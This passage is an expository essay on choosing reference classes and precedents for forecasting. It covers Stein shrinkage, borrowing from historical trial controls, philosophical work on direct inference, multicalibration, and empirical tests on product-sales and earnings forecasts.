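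Partial pooling pulls an estimate from a small sample further toward the expected level than an estimate from a large one. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from blood tests of 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. Adjusted for age, one city's infection rate was 29 percent above the expected level and another's was 21 percent above. The first figure came from a small sample and had a standard error of 30 percentage points, while the second had a standard error of 4. Shrinkage reduced the first city's excess to 3.5 percent and the second's to 19 percent, so the second city now ranked above the first.

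Shrinkage towards a common mean makes sense only if the groups are *exchangeable*, meaning that the forecaster has no reason beforehand to expect one to have a higher outcome than another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of a cancer drug that acts on a particular molecular target. Doctors expect the drug to work better in patients whose tumours have that target, so its effects in patients with and without the target aren't exchangeable. The FDA suggests putting known differences like this into the model first, after which the remaining differences may be exchangeable.

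Many precedents people use for large technological changes probably fail this test. Someone who thinks a new technology will spread faster than all earlier ones has a reason to expect an offset in one direction, and shrinkage would move the forecast the wrong way. They would have to estimate that offset separately.

### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris also tested shrinkage on baseball, where they could check the predictions. They took the batting averages (the share of turns at bat that produce a hit) of 18 major-league players after each had batted 45 times in the 1970 season, and tried to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The obvious prediction for each player is his own average so far. The alternative was the statistician Charles Stein's estimator, which moved each player's average toward the group average, in this case keeping about 21 percent of the distance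 between them.

They measured errors on a scale that made the variation from luck about equal for every player. The players' own averages had a total squared error of 17.56, compared with 5.01 for Stein's estimator, which was closer for 15 of the 18 players. After 45 turns at bat, most of the differences between the players were due to luck, so the other 17 players' records were a better guide to what to expect from a typical player than his own record was.

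Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He began the season with an average of .400, which shrinkage reduced to .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him as an extreme case, and they point out that his earlier seasons had already shown he was exceptionally good, so he wasn't exchangeable with the others. When they limited how far shrinkage could move any player, the estimate for Clemente improved to .351, but the total error for all 18 players rose to about 5.8.

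Willard James and Stein had proved in 1961 that the advantage of shrinkage extends beyond baseball. Suppose we have at least three independent estimates with normally distributed errors of the same known variance, and we move them all towards any initial guess by an amount that depends on how far they lie from it. The expected total squared error is then lower than if we had left them alone, whatever the true values are. If the guess is exactly right, the expected total for k quantities falls from k to 2, in units of the variance. The gain is small when the guess is poor, but it never disappears. If we estimate the centre from the same data, as in the baseball study, we need at least four quantities.

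The guarantee covers only the total expected squared error. According to Efron and Morris, the expected squared error for one of k quantities can be as much as about k/4 times what it would have been without shrinkage, or 4.6 times with 18 players. A forecaster with a single target case cares about only one of the estimates, which shrinkage can make much worse.

The theorem also holds for unrelated quantities, such as a batting average, the price of tea and the height of a bridge, if we put them on a common scale, so it provides no evidence that any precedent is relevant to the target. For a single forecast, the justification for shrinkage has to be the hierarchical model's assumption that the target resembles a random draw from the same population as the precedents.

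### Borrowing from earlier control groups

A randomised clinical trial compares patients who receive a new treatment with a control group who don't. Earlier trials for the same disease usually had control groups too, and using their results can reduce the number of new control patients a trial needs. Statisticians call this *borrowing*. The earlier groups add more evidence about how patients do without the new treatment, but it is more distant than the evidence from today's control group. If ordinary care has improved since the earlier trials, the control patients in those trials did worse than today's would, and borrowing makes the new treatment look better than it is.

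Most borrowing methods are Bayesian. Statisticians express the earlier evidence as a *prior distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a quantity, and then update it with the new data. In 2000, Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen set out the *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. In simple models this has the same effect as reducing the number of earlier patients, so 200 patients with a power of 0.3 count as 60. The FDA notes that the basic method is static, meaning that statisticians choose the power in advance and the discount stays the same however much the old and new results disagree.

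To build a *meta-analytic-predictive prior*, statisticians fit a hierarchical model to the earlier control groups. They estimate how much the true result varies between trials, predict the result for a new trial, and use that prediction as the prior. Less variation between the earlier trials leads to more borrowing from them, as *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) explains. In 2014 Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed a robust version, which mixes this prior with a much vaguer one. The weight on the vaguer prior represents the chance that the old data don't apply. In *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026), a weight of 0.2 corresponds to a 20 percent chance of conflict between old and new data.

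The new data then change the weights. Suppose earlier trials suggest that 30 percent of control patients will recover, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The vague part of the prior has the same centre, a standard deviation of 30 points and a weight of 0.2. The new trial has about 60 control patients, so its standard error is about 6 points. If 33 percent of them recover, the weight on the old data rises from 0.8 to 0.94, and the estimate is about 31 percent. If 55 percent recover, which would be very surprising given the old data, the weight on the old data falls to 0.12 and the estimate is about 52 percent. Without the vague part, the estimate in that second case would have been 40 percent.

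The method has more trouble with moderate conflict. If 45 percent recover, the old data keep a weight of 0.74, and the estimate is about 38 percent. If the true rate really is 45 percent, borrowing has caused an error of about 7 points. A small control group can't reliably distinguish a moderate difference from chance.

Fauvel and colleagues used simulated trials to measure how much this harms estimates. They based the simulations on six treatments tested in both adults and younger patients, and used the estimated effect in adults to help analyse a trial in the younger group. The table gives some of their results for squared error, relative to analysing the younger patients' trial alone. Its last column gives the share of nominal 95 percent intervals that contained the true value when the treatment had no effect in the younger group.

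| Method | Same effect as in adults | Half the effect | No effect | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Full pooling | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 | 4% |
| Robust mixture prior | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 88% |
| Commensurate prior | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 94% |

The *commensurate prior* treats the closeness of the two effects as unknown and uses the new data to help estimate it. Fauvel and colleagues thought it offered the best balance when statisticians chose its settings well. It almost eliminates the harm from borrowing when the effects conflict, but it also loses most of the benefit when they agree. Even full pooling had a smaller error than no borrowing when the effect in the younger group was only half as large.

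Regulators also care about false positives, the trials that declare an ineffective treatment effective. Full pooling typically produced them in 96 percent of simulated trials where the treatment had no effect, because the adult evidence was usually strong enough to give a positive result by itself. Borrowing also made real effects easier to detect. But when Fauvel and colleagues compared borrowing with ordinary tests that had the same false-positive rate, the chance of detecting an effect differed by less than one percentage point in about 94 percent of comparisons.

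Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) write in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* that statisticians may be unable to predict a conflict between old and new data, and that strict control of false positives generally rules out any gain in a trial's ability to detect real effects from using the old data. They therefore propose allowing more false positives, by an amount that depends on the observed conflict.

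Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, object to judging a method at one fixed true value while also holding the old data fixed. They point out that a Bayesian analysis has correct error rates on average over its prior distribution. They also think statisticians who worry about conflict between old and new data should include it in the model, for example with a parameter for the differences between trials, instead of adjusting the threshold for success. That seems the better way to represent the worry. But correct average error rates are reassuring only if the prior reasonably describes how often and how badly old data mislead.

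In draft guidance, the FDA allows some trials to rely on such a prior without the usual control of false positives, if the sponsor and the agency agree. It asks sponsors to justify the relevance of the old data, including how recent they are and whether care has changed since, and to simulate trials in which the old and new data conflict to plausible degrees. It also warns that borrowing from historical control groups typically requires more assumptions, and less plausible ones, than borrowing from randomised comparisons.

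The European Medicines Agency (EMA) hasn't settled its position on borrowing. At a workshop in June 2025, it gave particular attention to the limits of borrowing in small populations. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists the loss of control over false positives as an open question, with final advice due in June 2028. A separate EMA paper on external controls, *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), still describes randomised controlled trials as the gold standard.

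### When the target has no data yet

These methods reduce borrowing only after statisticians have seen some results from the new trial. Before the first patient's result, the robust prior in the recovery example still has a weight of 0.8 on the old data and a central forecast of 30 percent. The vague part only widens the uncertainty, raising the standard deviation from 5 points to about 14. This helps correct overconfidence, but it can't show whether the old recovery rate is too high or too low.

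Someone forecasting how a new technology will spread is in this position until people start to buy it. The first few years of sales then provide some data on the technology itself, but those early sales can have their own offset, like the early chapters of the curriculum team's textbook.

### Estimating the spread or assuming it

The main objection to weighting is that it replaces the choice of a reference class with the choice of a number that may be just as hard to justify. In the technology example, the forecast depended on the typical size of the distant group's offset. With one close precedent and one distant group, the forecaster's only evidence about that size is the 15-year gap between their results. If the errors are normally distributed, the likelihood of a 15-year gap differs by less than 15 percent across typical offsets of 2, 8 and 20 years, so the gap hardly helps the forecaster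 choose between forecasts of 16 and 27 years.

Estimates of the variance between groups improve only slowly as groups are added. Efron and Morris had 36 cities, and their estimate still had a standard error of about a third of its value. Forecasters of large social changes will rarely have 36 comparable groups. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (Röver and Friede, 2025) addresses the extreme case of only one earlier study, where the spread between studies has to come from outside the data. Like cross-validation, even a precise estimate of the variance can't show whether the target differs from the past groups more than they differ from each other.

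These are good reasons to distrust any single weighted forecast, but a forecaster who refuses to choose a number still makes an assumption about the distant group's offset. Using only the close precedent amounts to assuming that the offset could be arbitrarily large, and using only the distant group amounts to assuming that it is close to zero. Few people would defend either assumption explicitly. With explicit weights, a forecaster can state the assumed size of the offset, vary it and report where the conclusion changes. EMA's January 2026 paper lists such "tipping point" analyses among the topics for its future advice.

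In the technology example, the forecast is above 20 years only if the distant group's typical offset is more than about 7 years. Two people who disagree about whether the technology will take that long can then argue about whether an offset that large is plausible, and look at how much other groups of technologies have differed.

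## Philosophical arguments over narrow and broad reference classes

John Venn described the choice between close and distant precedents in *The Logic of Chance*, using the life expectancy of an Englishman called John Smith as his example. Smith also comes from a particular part of England and has countless other characteristics, many of which affect how long he is likely to live. Each one narrows the class of people to compare him with. Venn wrote that we reject the narrowest classes for "a practical rather than a theoretical reason", which is that too few people share some characteristics to give a reliable average.

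Hans Reichenbach later gave what became the standard rule, which is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works when the statistics for each class are either good or missing, but often they are merely poor. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference*, gives the example of Roland, an Austrian man. If 27.3 percent of Austrian men smoke and we know nothing else about him, a reasonable probability that he smokes is 27.3 percent, a step philosophers call *direct inference*. If we learn that he is 32, and that 35.7 percent of Austrian men of that age smoke, the narrower figure replaces the broader one. The choice is harder if we know only that the rate among 32-year-olds is between 20 and 50 percent.

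Wallmann calls this the conflict of narrowness and precision. The national figure is exact, but it differs by an unknown amount from the rate among men of Roland's age. The range for 32-year-olds avoids this problem but is too wide to be much use. Discarding the narrow class is often not an option. Wallmann points out that in personalised medicine, the narrowest class with reliable statistics can be too broad to help with a diagnosis.

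### Rules for choosing between intervals

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng (2001) proposed two rules for such cases. Under their *criterion of precision*, if one class's interval lies inside the other's, we use the tighter interval. Under their *criterion of specificity*, if neither interval lies inside the other, we use the interval for the narrower class. The criterion of precision applies to Roland because the national figure of 27.3 percent lies inside the range of 20 to 50 percent. The probability that he smokes is therefore 27.3 percent.

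Under one rule, vague information about a narrow class should displace exact information about a broad one only if the two disagree. But a tiny change can turn agreement into disagreement. In one of Wallmann's examples, the narrow class has a rate between 20 and 60 percent. If the broad class has a rate of exactly 20 percent, the answer is 20 percent. If the broad rate is 19 percent, it falls outside the range, and the answer becomes the whole interval from 20 to 60 percent. In another example with five nested classes, raising one end of one interval from 19 to 20 percent moves the answer from 40–80 percent to 21–22 percent. Surveys aren't accurate enough for a forecaster to rely on a rule that is so sensitive to small differences.

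The rules also treat every value in an interval alike. When an interval comes from a sample, values near the middle usually fit the sample better than values at the ends. A rate of 20 percent from a broad class is therefore a poor estimate for a narrow class whose sample suggests 20 to 60 percent, but a forecaster who follows the criterion of precision would use it without adjustment.

M. Stone's 1987 counterexample shows how this can lead to a bad bet. The Ace Urn Company fills urns with red and black balls, and 51 percent of the balls it orders are red. In its Taiwan Division, the proportion is somewhere between 1 and 52 percent. Someone draws a ball from an urn labelled as made in Taiwan, and you win a meal if you guess the colour. The company-wide figure lies inside the division's range, so under Kyburg and Teng's rules the probability of red is 51 percent and you should guess red. Stone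 and Wallmann would guess black, because almost all of the division's range is below one half.

Black seems the better guess, but the range alone doesn't establish this. If we knew that the company's divisions always order nearly the same mix of colours, 51 percent would be a good estimate for Taiwan too. A broad figure is a better guide to a narrow one when the narrow classes differ less from one another, and neither rule takes this into account.

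### The case for the narrowest class

Most philosophers who wrote about direct inference took it for granted that a known frequency in a narrow class is better than one in a broad class. The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, set out to prove it. The simplest version of the argument uses squared error. Suppose a share f of the men in a class smoke, and we can't tell the men apart in any way that matters, so we give each of them the same probability v. For smokers the error is 1 − v, and for non-smokers it is v. The average squared error is

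f(1 − v)² + (1 − f)v² = (v − f)² + f(1 − f).

The last term doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest when v equals f, the frequency in the class. If 35.7 percent of 32-year-olds smoke, a forecaster who gives each of them that probability has an average squared error of 0.230, compared with 0.237 for one who uses the national 27.3 percent. The error is only about 3 percent smaller because most of it comes from some of the men smoking and others not.

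Thorn proves the same result for every *proper scoring rule*, meaning any measure under which forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. The result fails for some measures that look reasonable. If we average the absolute errors instead of the squared errors, the best policy is to say that no 32-year-old smokes. This gives an average error of 0.357, compared with 0.459 for reporting the true frequency.

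If the frequency in the narrow class is unknown, Thorn uses its expected value, the average of the possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities. This minimises expected inaccuracy only relative to those probabilities, so the forecast can be badly wrong if they are.

The proof also covers the errors for everyone in the class, while a forecaster may care only about Roland. The philosopher John Pollock, whom Wallmann quotes, answered that "all cases are single cases". Someone who always reasons this way will tend to be right across many single cases. That seems good enough for insurers, but it is less reassuring to someone who will make only one forecast of a particular kind. Jon Williamson is more cautious and prefers to minimise the worst-case expected loss. If a sample suggests a rate of 25 percent, with a credible range of 10 to 40, his approach gives 40 percent, the value in the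 range closest to even odds.

The theorem for known frequencies also leaves out sampling error, which is a larger gap in practice. Suppose the only evidence about 32-year-olds is a random sample of n of them, and we use the smoking rate in the sample as v. The expected value of (v − f)² is then f(1 − f)/n. If we use the national figure as v instead, (v − f)² is the square of its offset of 8.4 percentage points. The national figure is therefore more accurate on average when the sample has 32 men or fewer. So the preference for narrow classes is compatible with the bias–variance tradeoff. Thorn's result identifies the number a forecaster should try to estimate, but when the sample is small, the broad class can still give a better estimate of it.

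### Estimating a narrow frequency from a broad one

Thorn also gives a method for working out the expected frequency in a narrow class from the known frequency in a broad one. His example is Bill, a soldier in Company B. The company has 100 soldiers, 25 of whom are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill belongs to its ten-person command unit, which has either two or three NCOs, but we don't know which number is correct.

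Thorn considers every group of ten soldiers from the company that contains two or three NCOs. Slightly more than half of these groups contain two. If we treat the command unit as a random pick from these groups, it is slightly more likely to contain two NCOs than three, so the probability that Bill is an NCO is just under 25 percent. If we knew nothing about the number of NCOs in the unit, the same reasoning would give exactly 25 percent, the share of NCOs in the whole company.

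When the narrow class is large, Thorn's method gives nearly all the weight to the figure for the broad class. Suppose there are 50,000 Austrian men aged 32. Of all the possible groups of 50,000 Austrian men, about 99 percent have a smoking rate within half a percentage point of 27.3 percent. The method therefore gives Roland a probability of almost exactly 27.3 percent, and learning that the rate among 32-year-olds is between 20 and 50 percent makes no difference. If the Taiwan Division orders 100,000 balls for Stone's urn, the method gives red a probability of about 51 percent, which leads to the same bad bet as the criterion of precision.

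Wallmann finds odd results in small classes as well. If the command unit has either 20 or 40 percent NCOs, the probability that Bill is an NCO is about 27 percent. Raising the higher possibility from 40 to 60 percent lowers that probability to about 22 percent. This makes sense if the unit is a random sample, since ten randomly chosen soldiers are much less likely to include six NCOs than four, but Wallmann objects that the unit isn't a random sample.

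People single out classes because they think membership affects the outcome, and they are often right. Smoking rates in the United States vary widely by gender, age, education and poverty. Such large differences would be almost impossible if those groups were random subsets of the population. Wallmann therefore replaces the set of all possible subsets with the subclasses that people use in direct inference. He calls the spread of frequencies across these subclasses the *natural distribution* and uses it as a prior that a forecaster updates with data on the narrow class.

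Wallmann's example is a random sample of 16 members of the narrow class, 8 of whom have the characteristic. If the true frequency is f, the probability of any particular sequence with 8 such members is f⁸(1 − f)⁸. This probability is highest when f is 50 percent, about 3,500 times as high as when f is 10 percent. Wallmann doesn't calculate a final probability, because he leaves the natural distribution for further research. We can complete the example for Roland by assuming that the rates in subclasses follow a beta distribution, a standard prior for proportions, with an average of 27.3 percent. The table shows the resulting probability that Roland smokes when half the 32-year-olds in the sample smoke.

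| Assumed spread of subclass rates (standard deviation, in percentage points) | 8 smokers out of 16 | 80 smokers out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 31% | 43% |
| 10 | 38% | 48% |
| 20 | 45% | 49% |

Random groups of 50,000 men would have a spread of 0.2 points, and with that prior even 160 observations hardly change the answer. The larger spreads give ordinary partial pooling, without a sudden jump like the one between 19 and 20 percent.

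Wallmann suggests estimating the natural distribution by collecting direct inferences that people have made and recording the frequencies in the subclasses they used. Someone would still have to decide which inferences to collect. This choice matters because smoking rates by age may vary less than smoking rates by education, and both may vary less than rates of some other habit. The choice is itself a reference class problem, although a forecaster will often have more data for it than on the narrow class itself. Wallmann and Hawthorne raise a different difficulty in *Admissibility troubles for Bayesian direct inference principles*. They show that, on any Bayesian account, several kinds of seemingly innocent statements can undermine a direct inference.

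In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn credits Wallmann with showing that the original method gives implausible answers when the information about the narrow class comes from a sample, but he still defends the method when that information comes from a complete count. When there is only a sample, he first uses it to work out how probable various ranges for the frequency in the narrow class are, and then uses the broad class to weigh the values within each range.

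He gives the example of Bavaria, where 20 percent of voters chose the Social Democrats, and a sample of 1,000 voters from Nuremberg, where 40 percent did. His revised method puts the expected share for Nuremberg between 38.6 and 39.9 percent. With a sample of 100, it gives 35.7 to 39.4 percent. If the spread among subclasses were 10 points, Wallmann's approach would give about 37 percent for the smaller sample. The two philosophers would then hardly disagree about the forecast.

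### Choosing a class by model selection

In court, each side has an incentive to propose the reference class that suits its case, and can manipulate the statistics if no principle favours one class over another. The legal scholar Edward Cheng (2009) lists lawsuits over toxic substances, property valuation and drug smuggling among the areas where this matters. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, he proposes that courts borrow *model selection*, the methods statisticians use to choose between competing models of the same data.

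Each way of dividing people into classes is a model with a separate rate to estimate for each class. Finer divisions always fit the existing data at least as well, because they have more rates to adjust. Model selection criteria therefore subtract a penalty for each extra rate, so narrower classes are chosen only if they improve the fit by more than the added penalty.

Suppose a survey of 1,000 Austrian men finds 273 smokers, including 8 of the 16 men aged 32. Giving the 32-year-olds their own smoking rate improves the fit by 3.8, measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood. The Akaike information criterion has a penalty of 2 for the extra rate, so the separate class scores better, and the probability that Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man, smokes is 50 percent. The Bayesian information criterion has a penalty equal to the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is 6.9 here, so a single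 class scores better and the probability is 27.3 percent.

If a court adopted one criterion in advance, it would at least be harder for lawyers to choose whichever class suits their case. But two standard criteria lead to opposite choices in this example, and using either one means picking a single class, when a weighted estimate would fall between the two. Model selection also needs data on members of both classes, so it can't be used to decide whether a class should have its own rate if nobody has observed any of its members.

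### Classes that overlap

Roland's classes are nested, since every 32-year-old Austrian man is an Austrian man, but often neither class contains the other. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010), a comment on Cheng's proposal, gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't. A rule that prefers narrower classes doesn't help here unless we have statistics on Republican Quakers.

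On the traditional view, which goes back to Reichenbach, we can't draw any inference in such a case. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) rejects this view. Kyburg and Teng take the smallest interval that covers the answers from both classes. This is cautious, but if 90 percent of Quakers and 10 percent of Republicans were pacifists, it would tell us only that Nixon's probability of being a pacifist was between 10 and 90 percent.

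Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's version of an example about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only ten paid. Ten attendees were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he didn't pay is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 10 percent based on the Scouts and 33 percent based on the Canadians.

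In fact, these numbers show that Alfred must have paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Someone who looked only at the percentages for Scouts and Canadians, and combined them by Kyburg and Teng's rule, would have put his chance of not paying between 10 and 33 percent. If twelve people had paid, the numbers would not settle whether Alfred was one of them. Still, checking how classes overlap is worthwhile before concluding that the evidence on them is deadlocked.

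Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argues that the problem affects other accounts of probability as well as frequentism. Someone who thinks of probabilities as physical tendencies has to specify which features of the situation produce the tendency. Someone who thinks of them as degrees of support has to specify which evidence counts and how to describe the possibilities. A subjectivist who allows any coherent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but can't explain why one person's probabilities are a better guide to action than another's. Hájek concludes that the accounts that avoid the problem are too uninformative to be useful.

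Part of Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Roland then has one probability of smoking given that he is an Austrian man and another given that he is also 32, and the two don't contradict each other. This removes the puzzle of which one is Roland's real probability, but Hájek concedes that a forecaster still has to decide which one to act on.

### One prediction or many

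Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes less serious when a forecaster makes many predictions of the same kind. An insurer estimating the probability that a customer called Alice will die within a year can group her with other customers in many ways, and the data may not show which grouping is best. A statistical model makes such choices for every customer, so one might expect many predictions to be arbitrary, with equally good models giving very different answers for the same people.

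Their argument begins with a test of whether a model is *consistent* with a reference class, meaning that its average prediction for the members is close to the share who have the outcome. If a hospital's model gives a group of patients an average readmission risk of 30 percent, and 21 percent of them return, the model fails the test for that group. The hospital can lower all its predictions for those patients by 9 percentage points, which reduces the model's average squared error by 0.09² multiplied by the group's share of all patients.

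Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed in 2018 that repeating this correction can make a model consistent with any chosen collection of classes, provided each class is large enough to measure. They called the result *multicalibration*. The classes can overlap, so the model can be right on average about Boy Scouts and also about Canadians. But two models could be multicalibrated for the same classes and still disagree about many individuals.

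Roth and Tolbert then use the disagreement to define a new class. Suppose a hospital has two models, A and B, whose predictions differ by more than 10 percentage points for 1,000 of its 10,000 patients. The hospital splits these 1,000 into patients for whom A predicts the higher risk and patients for whom B does. At least one group must contain 500 or more patients. Say A predicts the higher risk for 600 of them, and its predictions for those 600 average 30 percent while B's average 18 percent.

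The hospital now checks what percentage of patients in such a group actually return. The two models' average predictions are more than 10 points apart, so at least one of them must be off by more than 5. If 21 percent return, A is off by 9 points and B by 3. The hospital corrects A for this group and compares the two models again. If they still disagree too often, it repeats the procedure with a group they now disagree about.

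The process has to end, because each correction lowers a model's squared error by at least a minimum amount, and squared error can't fall below zero. In Roth and Tolbert's example, two models start with squared errors of at most 0.1. Leaving out constant factors, they need about 800 rounds and 34,000 observations to agree within 5 points on 95 percent of people, with 95 percent confidence. The number of observations doesn't depend on how much detail the models use to describe each person. But the guarantee only concerns how closely the models agree, and finding an accurate model can still run into the curse of dimensionality and take far more data.

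Oliver Buchholz argued in 2023 that deep neural networks may already avoid the reference class problem, since they can learn from very detailed descriptions without overfitting. Roth and Tolbert disagree, because researchers have found that equally accurate networks often make different predictions for the same people. Roth and Tolbert's procedure removes most of these differences, but it must be applied separately, with additional data.

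Agreement between two models doesn't show that either uses the best class. Two models that give every Austrian man a 27.3 percent chance of smoking agree perfectly, so the procedure would not change them, even if smoking rates vary widely by age. Someone would have to propose age as a class to test. The result is also of limited use for Alice, who may be among the 5 percent of people on whom the models still disagree. Even if they agree about her, the guarantee, like the one for Stein's estimator, applies to the group, not to any one member.

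The procedure also needs new observations from the same population as the people in question. A single event, such as AI's effect on economic growth, has no group of similar cases on which two forecasters can test their disagreement. They can only wait for the outcome, and one outcome is weak evidence. If one forecaster gave an event a 60 percent chance and another gave it 20 percent, its occurrence favours the first by only three to one.

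## Tests that varied how many precedents a forecast used

Company accounts and sales records contain thousands of cases whose outcomes are known. Researchers can forecast each one from earlier cases and see how the errors change with the number of precedents. About five precedents worked best in a study with 23 past cases to choose from, and about ninety worked best in a study with tens of thousands. How forecasters measured similarity often mattered more than how many precedents they used.

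### Forecasting new gadgets from old ones

A company about to launch a product has no sales to extrapolate, so researchers often recommend forecasting from the sales of similar older products. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) tested this advice on US consumer electronics. The precedents were 23 products launched before 1995, including black-and-white televisions, fax machines and cordless phones. The products to be forecast were 21 later ones, such as DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones.

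They described sales with the Bass model, a standard formula for how new products spread. In any year,

new buyers = (p + q × share of the market that has already bought) × people who haven't yet bought.

Here p measures how readily people buy without regard to others, and q measures how strongly they imitate earlier buyers. Goodwin and colleagues estimated p and q for each older product, averaged them over the chosen precedents and used the averages to forecast the new product's yearly sales. They took the market size from the new product's own later sales, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. This makes all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, but it doesn't favour any one of them.

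To find the nearest precedents, they compared products on 13 characteristics, such as whether a product was portable and how many days someone on an average income had to work to buy it. The table gives the average error as a percentage of a product's average yearly sales. The last column leaves out personal video recorders, an outlier with errors of over 200 percent for some methods.

| Precedents used | All 21 products | Without the outlier |
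|---|---|---|
| One chosen at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Nearest one | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| Nearest three | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Nearest five | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| All 23 | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Best one, chosen with hindsight | 30.1% | 29.8% |

Averaging all 23 products, regardless of similarity, gave a smaller error than using the single nearest product for 17 of the 21 targets. For DVD players, the error was 113 percent with the nearest product, 27 percent with all 23, and 16 percent with the nearest five.

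Goodwin and colleagues also found no significant difference in error between the nearest product and a random one (p = 0.33). This is weak evidence that similarity is useless, because the nearest product had a smaller error than the average random choice for 15 of the 21 targets, and a test this small can easily miss a modest benefit.

A forecaster who knew which single older product would work best for each target would have had an error of only 30 percent. Picking the most similar product instead of a random one reduced the error by about a ninth as much as picking the best one would have. Some of the remaining improvement was unachievable, because the best of 23 guesses is always partly lucky. But the similarity measure probably also limited the improvement, because it weighted all 13 characteristics equally. When Goodwin and colleagues used regression to predict p and q instead, only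 a few characteristics mattered. They suspect that the irrelevant characteristics cancelled out the benefit of the relevant ones.

Without the outlier, the errors fall as the number of nearest products rises from one to five and are higher again with all 23, as theory predicts. The increase at 23 disappears when the outlier is included. The nearest five did better than all 23 for 15 of the 21 targets, so choosing similar products probably helped somewhat, but the results can't establish the best number to use because the pattern depends on a single product.

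Goodwin and colleagues also averaged products drawn at random, trying every number from 1 to 22 and repeating each draw 1,000 times. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six products, which is why they advise that using more gains little. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because when products are drawn from a pool of 23 without repeats, the variance of their average is 84 percent lower with five products than with one, whatever the products are. Since randomly drawn products don't become less similar to the target as their number grows, this test can show when more averaging stops helping, but not when dissimilarity starts to do harm.

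### An error that more products couldn't remove

People took up the newer products faster, which was a problem for all these methods. Goodwin and colleagues estimate that q rose by 0.485 on average between the two periods, after allowing for the length of the sales records. For a product with ten years of sales, the average among the targets, their full equation implies a smaller rise, from about 0.36 to 0.65. With p at 0.02, that change would move the peak in sales from about seven and a half years after launch to about five.

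This is a shared offset. Averaging evened out the differences in q among older products, but the average was too low for the new ones. Even the regression, which used the characteristics of each new product, underestimated q by 0.26 on average. Word of mouth on the internet may have made imitation stronger, or rapidly falling prices may have made high-technology products spread faster. Nobody forecasting in 1995 could have measured either effect on products that didn't exist yet.

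A pool can forecast badly when its offset is large, as two published averages show. Goodwin and colleagues tried the average p and q from two earlier lists of consumer electronics. The average from a list of 13 products gave an error of 103 percent, far worse than a single product chosen at random. The average from a list of nine products gave an error of 69 percent, about the same as a random product. The records in these lists began in 1964 and 1974 on average, compared with 1979 for the 23 products in the main test. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the age of the lists may be one reason for the poor results.

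Goodwin and colleagues checked whether a narrower product category would help, using data on 54 products in five groups, including farm equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the sales record, they found no significant differences in p or q between the groups. So a forecaster who limited the class to consumer electronics would have gained little.

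They recommend using recent products, or using older ones and raising q to allow for the trend. Recent products have short sales records, which tend to make estimates of q too high. Raising q requires a forecast of the trend, which could be wrong. Still, a rough correction in the right direction would probably have helped more than adding another twenty old products.

### Ninety similar company histories

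*Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Easton, Kapons and colleagues, 2021) searched a much larger record. To forecast a company's earnings for the next year, it looked for companies whose recent earnings had followed a similar path and took the median of what those companies went on to earn. Each precedent was a *firm-year*, meaning one company in one year, and could come from any industry and any of the ten most recent years with known outcomes. The paper divided earnings by the company's stock-market value to make companies of very different sizes comparable.

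Easton and colleagues illustrate the method with a forecast of Walmart's 2011 earnings from ten closely matched neighbours, one of which was Walmart itself a year earlier. The neighbours' next-year earnings ranged from 1.5 to 8.4 percent of their market value, with a median of 7.6 percent. Applying the median to Walmart's market value of about $202 billion gives a forecast of $15.4 billion. Using only one neighbour could have given a forecast from $3 billion to $17 billion, depending on which one was chosen.

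They chose the settings on 55,905 firm-years that ended in 1995. They tried from 10 to 200 neighbours in steps of ten, and compared companies on one to five years of earnings. The best combination was 90 neighbours and two years of earnings. They then tested the method on 62,710 firm-years from 1998 to 2018.

Easton and colleagues define 90 as the number of neighbours beyond which adding ten more no longer reduces the error by a statistically significant amount. It is not the point at which dissimilar companies begin to make the forecast worse. With more than 50,000 forecasts, very small improvements can be statistically significant, so a smaller study would probably have settled on a lower number.

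The earlier algebra suggests that a forecaster with ten good matches would have little reason to search for eighty more. If neighbours have no offset and their luck is independent, the variance of their average falls from 10 percent of s² with ten neighbours to about 1 percent with ninety. But the target's own luck also contributes to the error, so the typical miss falls by only about 4 percent.

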